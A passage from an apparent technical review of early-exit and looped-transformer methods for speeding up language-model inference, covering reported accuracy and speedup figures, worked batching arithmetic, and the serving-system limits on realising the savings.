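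Kaplan's estimates are more favourable. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they give speedups of 1.14, 1.31 and 1.38 times when about 26%, 52% and 60% of tokens exit. Counting one output step for every token reproduces these figures, but counting two for tokens that fail the confidence test lowers them to about 1.07, 1.25 and 1.33. On a laptop, Kaplan measured 1.12, 1.30 and 1.35, but set the exit rates in advance instead of computing each token's confidence during the run, so the laptop timings may not include the extra step. The highest speedup was for arithmetic at a threshold of 0.85, where the model solved only 34 of the 60 problems.

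Tests that needed less computation were less reliable. The distance the internal vector moved between neighbouring layers was almost unrelated to whether the early token was acceptable. A simple classifier applied directly to the vector worked better, but was still clearly less reliable than the full probability.

### Loops added to trained models

Extra loops add computation, but they need the same kind of comparison. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added loops to trained language models and compared each one with a model that had the same training but no loop. If a loop repeats m of a model's N layers, each token takes about (N + m)/N times as much computation. Repeating six of 24 layers, for instance, adds 25%.

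The loop helped only the smallest model. After a short finetuning on written reasoning, average accuracy on two mathematics tests was:

| Parameters | Without loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion | 86.5% | 85.9% |

The 0.8-billion-parameter looped model also did better than its twin at equal FLOPs, even when the twin could use the spare computation to write longer answers. Part of the gain came from finishing answers that would otherwise have hit the length limit. Budget forcing, a rule that ends the reasoning shortly before the limit, fixes the same problem with no extra computation per token. It raised the twin's accuracy by ten points, to well above that of the looped model without the rule. When both models used the rule, the looped model scored higher, at 57.3% to the twin's 54.8%.

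The larger models had room to improve. In a longer finetuning with five tests, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 7.9 points higher than the 4-billion one. If scores rose with computation at the same rate in the loop, its 29% extra computation should have added about 2.5 points to the smaller model's score. It added 0.0, with a margin of error of 1.1.

On a graphics processor, the loop raised the 0.8-billion-parameter model's time per token from 20.6 to 25.3 milliseconds. The unlooped 4-billion-parameter model took 29.2 milliseconds and was far more accurate, but needed about five times the memory. Sukthanker and Cameron conclude that adding such a loop makes sense only when the model can't be larger, for example on a phone.

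Tests of loops that run on every token leave open whether looping only some tokens would be worth the computation. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this question with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It found that adding fixed loops after pretraining, in the style of Ouro or Huginn, gave lower accuracy than the unlooped model for the same computation. In the Ouro-style model, the second loop changed the loss by at most 0.001 on 52% of tokens, raised it by more than that on 22%, and lowered it by more than that on only about a quarter.

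Their own model, TaH2, learns which tokens to loop. During training, it runs one extra loop on tokens that have stopped, measures whether the loss falls, and uses the result to train the stopping decision. This table shows average accuracy on ten tests:

| Model | Accuracy | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
| No loop | 37.7% | 1.00× |
| Ouro-style, two loops for every token | 37.3% | 1.91× |
| TaH2 design, two loops for every token | 39.4% | 1.99× |
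| TaH2, up to two loops | 40.6% | 1.21× |

More than half of TaH2's gain over the unlooped model came from its design and training, since the version with fixed loops was already 1.7 points ahead. Choosing which tokens to loop added 1.2 points and removed most of the extra computation. On competition mathematics, the unlooped model's accuracy levelled off at 12.0% as its answers grew longer, while You and colleagues report 15.4% for TaH2 with the same total computation.

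TaH2 also improved models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, by 3.2 and 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that Sukthanker and Cameron's larger models needed selective looping, because the two studies used different models and TaH2 had several times as much post-training. Better finishing could also explain some of TaH2's gain, as it did for the 0.8-billion-parameter loop.

### Why skipped layers may not save time

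TaH2 uses 22% more FLOPs per token than the unlooped model but takes 30 to 34% longer, even with software built to process tokens at different depths together. Much of the gap between the increase in FLOPs and the increase in time comes from batching. To run a layer, a GPU must load the layer's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic for a single token. Servers therefore process tokens from many conversations together, so that the weights are loaded once for all of them.

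Suppose an eight-layer model processes a batch of four tokens from different conversations, and they exit after layers 2, 2, 3 and 8. The model performs 2 + 2 + 3 + 8 = 15 layer applications instead of 4 × 8 = 32, a saving of 53%. All four tokens go through the first two layers, two go through the third, and one goes through the other five. But that last token still has to go through all eight layers in sequence, so a server that waits for the whole batch saves almost no time.

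If loading a layer takes 1 millisecond and processing each token adds 0.05, running all 4 tokens through all 8 layers takes 8 × (1 + 4 × 0.05) = 9.6 milliseconds. With exits, all 8 layers still have to be loaded, but they process 15 tokens in total instead of 32, which takes 8 × 1 + 15 × 0.05 = 8.75 milliseconds, only 9% less. If loading took no time, exits would save the full 53%, so they help more in very large batches, where arithmetic takes most of the time. They also help when a model serves one person at a time, as on a laptop, because a layer doesn't have to be loaded if the only token being processed skips it.

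In a looped network, where tokens at different loops can share a batch, the server can put a new token in the place of one that exits. If the four exits above are loops instead of layers, and later tokens have the same mix of depths, the average time per token is:

| Schedule | Time per token |
|---|---|
| Every token runs eight loops | 2.40 ms |
| Tokens exit and their places stay empty | 2.19 ms |
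| Tokens exit and new ones take their places | 1.13 ms |

In a network with distinct layers, the new token would need layer 1's weights while the others needed layer 4's. Le and colleagues note that even in a looped network, parameters specific to one loop can restrict which tokens share a batch.

### Refilling batches in a working system

*Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025), an early proposal for filling the empty places, estimated a theoretical speedup of two to three times. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) built a complete system in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* and measured smaller gains. At their chosen exit thresholds, Ouro generated 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as on a server that runs every token for the maximum number of loops, and Huginn generated 1.30 to 1.37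 times as many. Schwethelm and colleagues also point out that an earlier test of Mixture-of-Recursions, which found a speedup of up to 2.06 times, left out the time for reading prompts, scheduling and updating the cache.

Their system achieved 96 to 99% of the speedup they estimated Ouro's exits could give, so better scheduling could add little. Further speedups would require models that exit earlier without losing accuracy.

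Part of the limit is the time spent reading the prompt, which their exits don't shorten. If a share α of the time goes to reading prompts and exits make the rest S times as fast, the overall speedup is

1 / (α + (1 − α)/S).

Suppose Ouro averages 2.5 of its four loops, which makes generation about 1.6 times as fast. The overall speedup is 1.56 when reading the prompt takes 4% of the time, but only 1.32 when it takes 36%, the highest share in these tests.

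Huginn gained less from refilling because half of its distinct layers are outside the loop. Before a conversation's next token can fill an empty place in the batch, the finished token has to go through the closing layers and the new one through the opening layers. Running these layers for one token at a time is inefficient, so Huginn did best when the server let the batch shrink instead of refilling it.

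The server also can't assemble the next batch until it has computed which tokens will exit. To keep the processor from waiting after every loop, Schwethelm and colleagues make the exit decision one loop early, so every token runs at least two loops. Predicting a token's full depth before it enters the loop would give the server more time to assemble batches, but they consider this hard to do reliably.

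The key-value cache can offset some of the savings. If each loop has its own entries, the server must reserve memory for the maximum depth and fill in entries for the loops a token skips. Sharing one entry among all the loops cuts this memory to a quarter in a four-loop model, but the model may need special training to stay accurate. In long conversations, reading the cache also takes up more of each loop's time.

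Schwethelm and colleagues ran their speed tests on a single graphics processor, replaying exits they had already recorded. The tests left out several features of commercial services, such as running a model across many processors or reusing the stored beginning of a prompt. Standard batching systems such as vLLM can't handle tokens with different numbers of loops, so to get these savings a company would need to change its serving software as well as its model.
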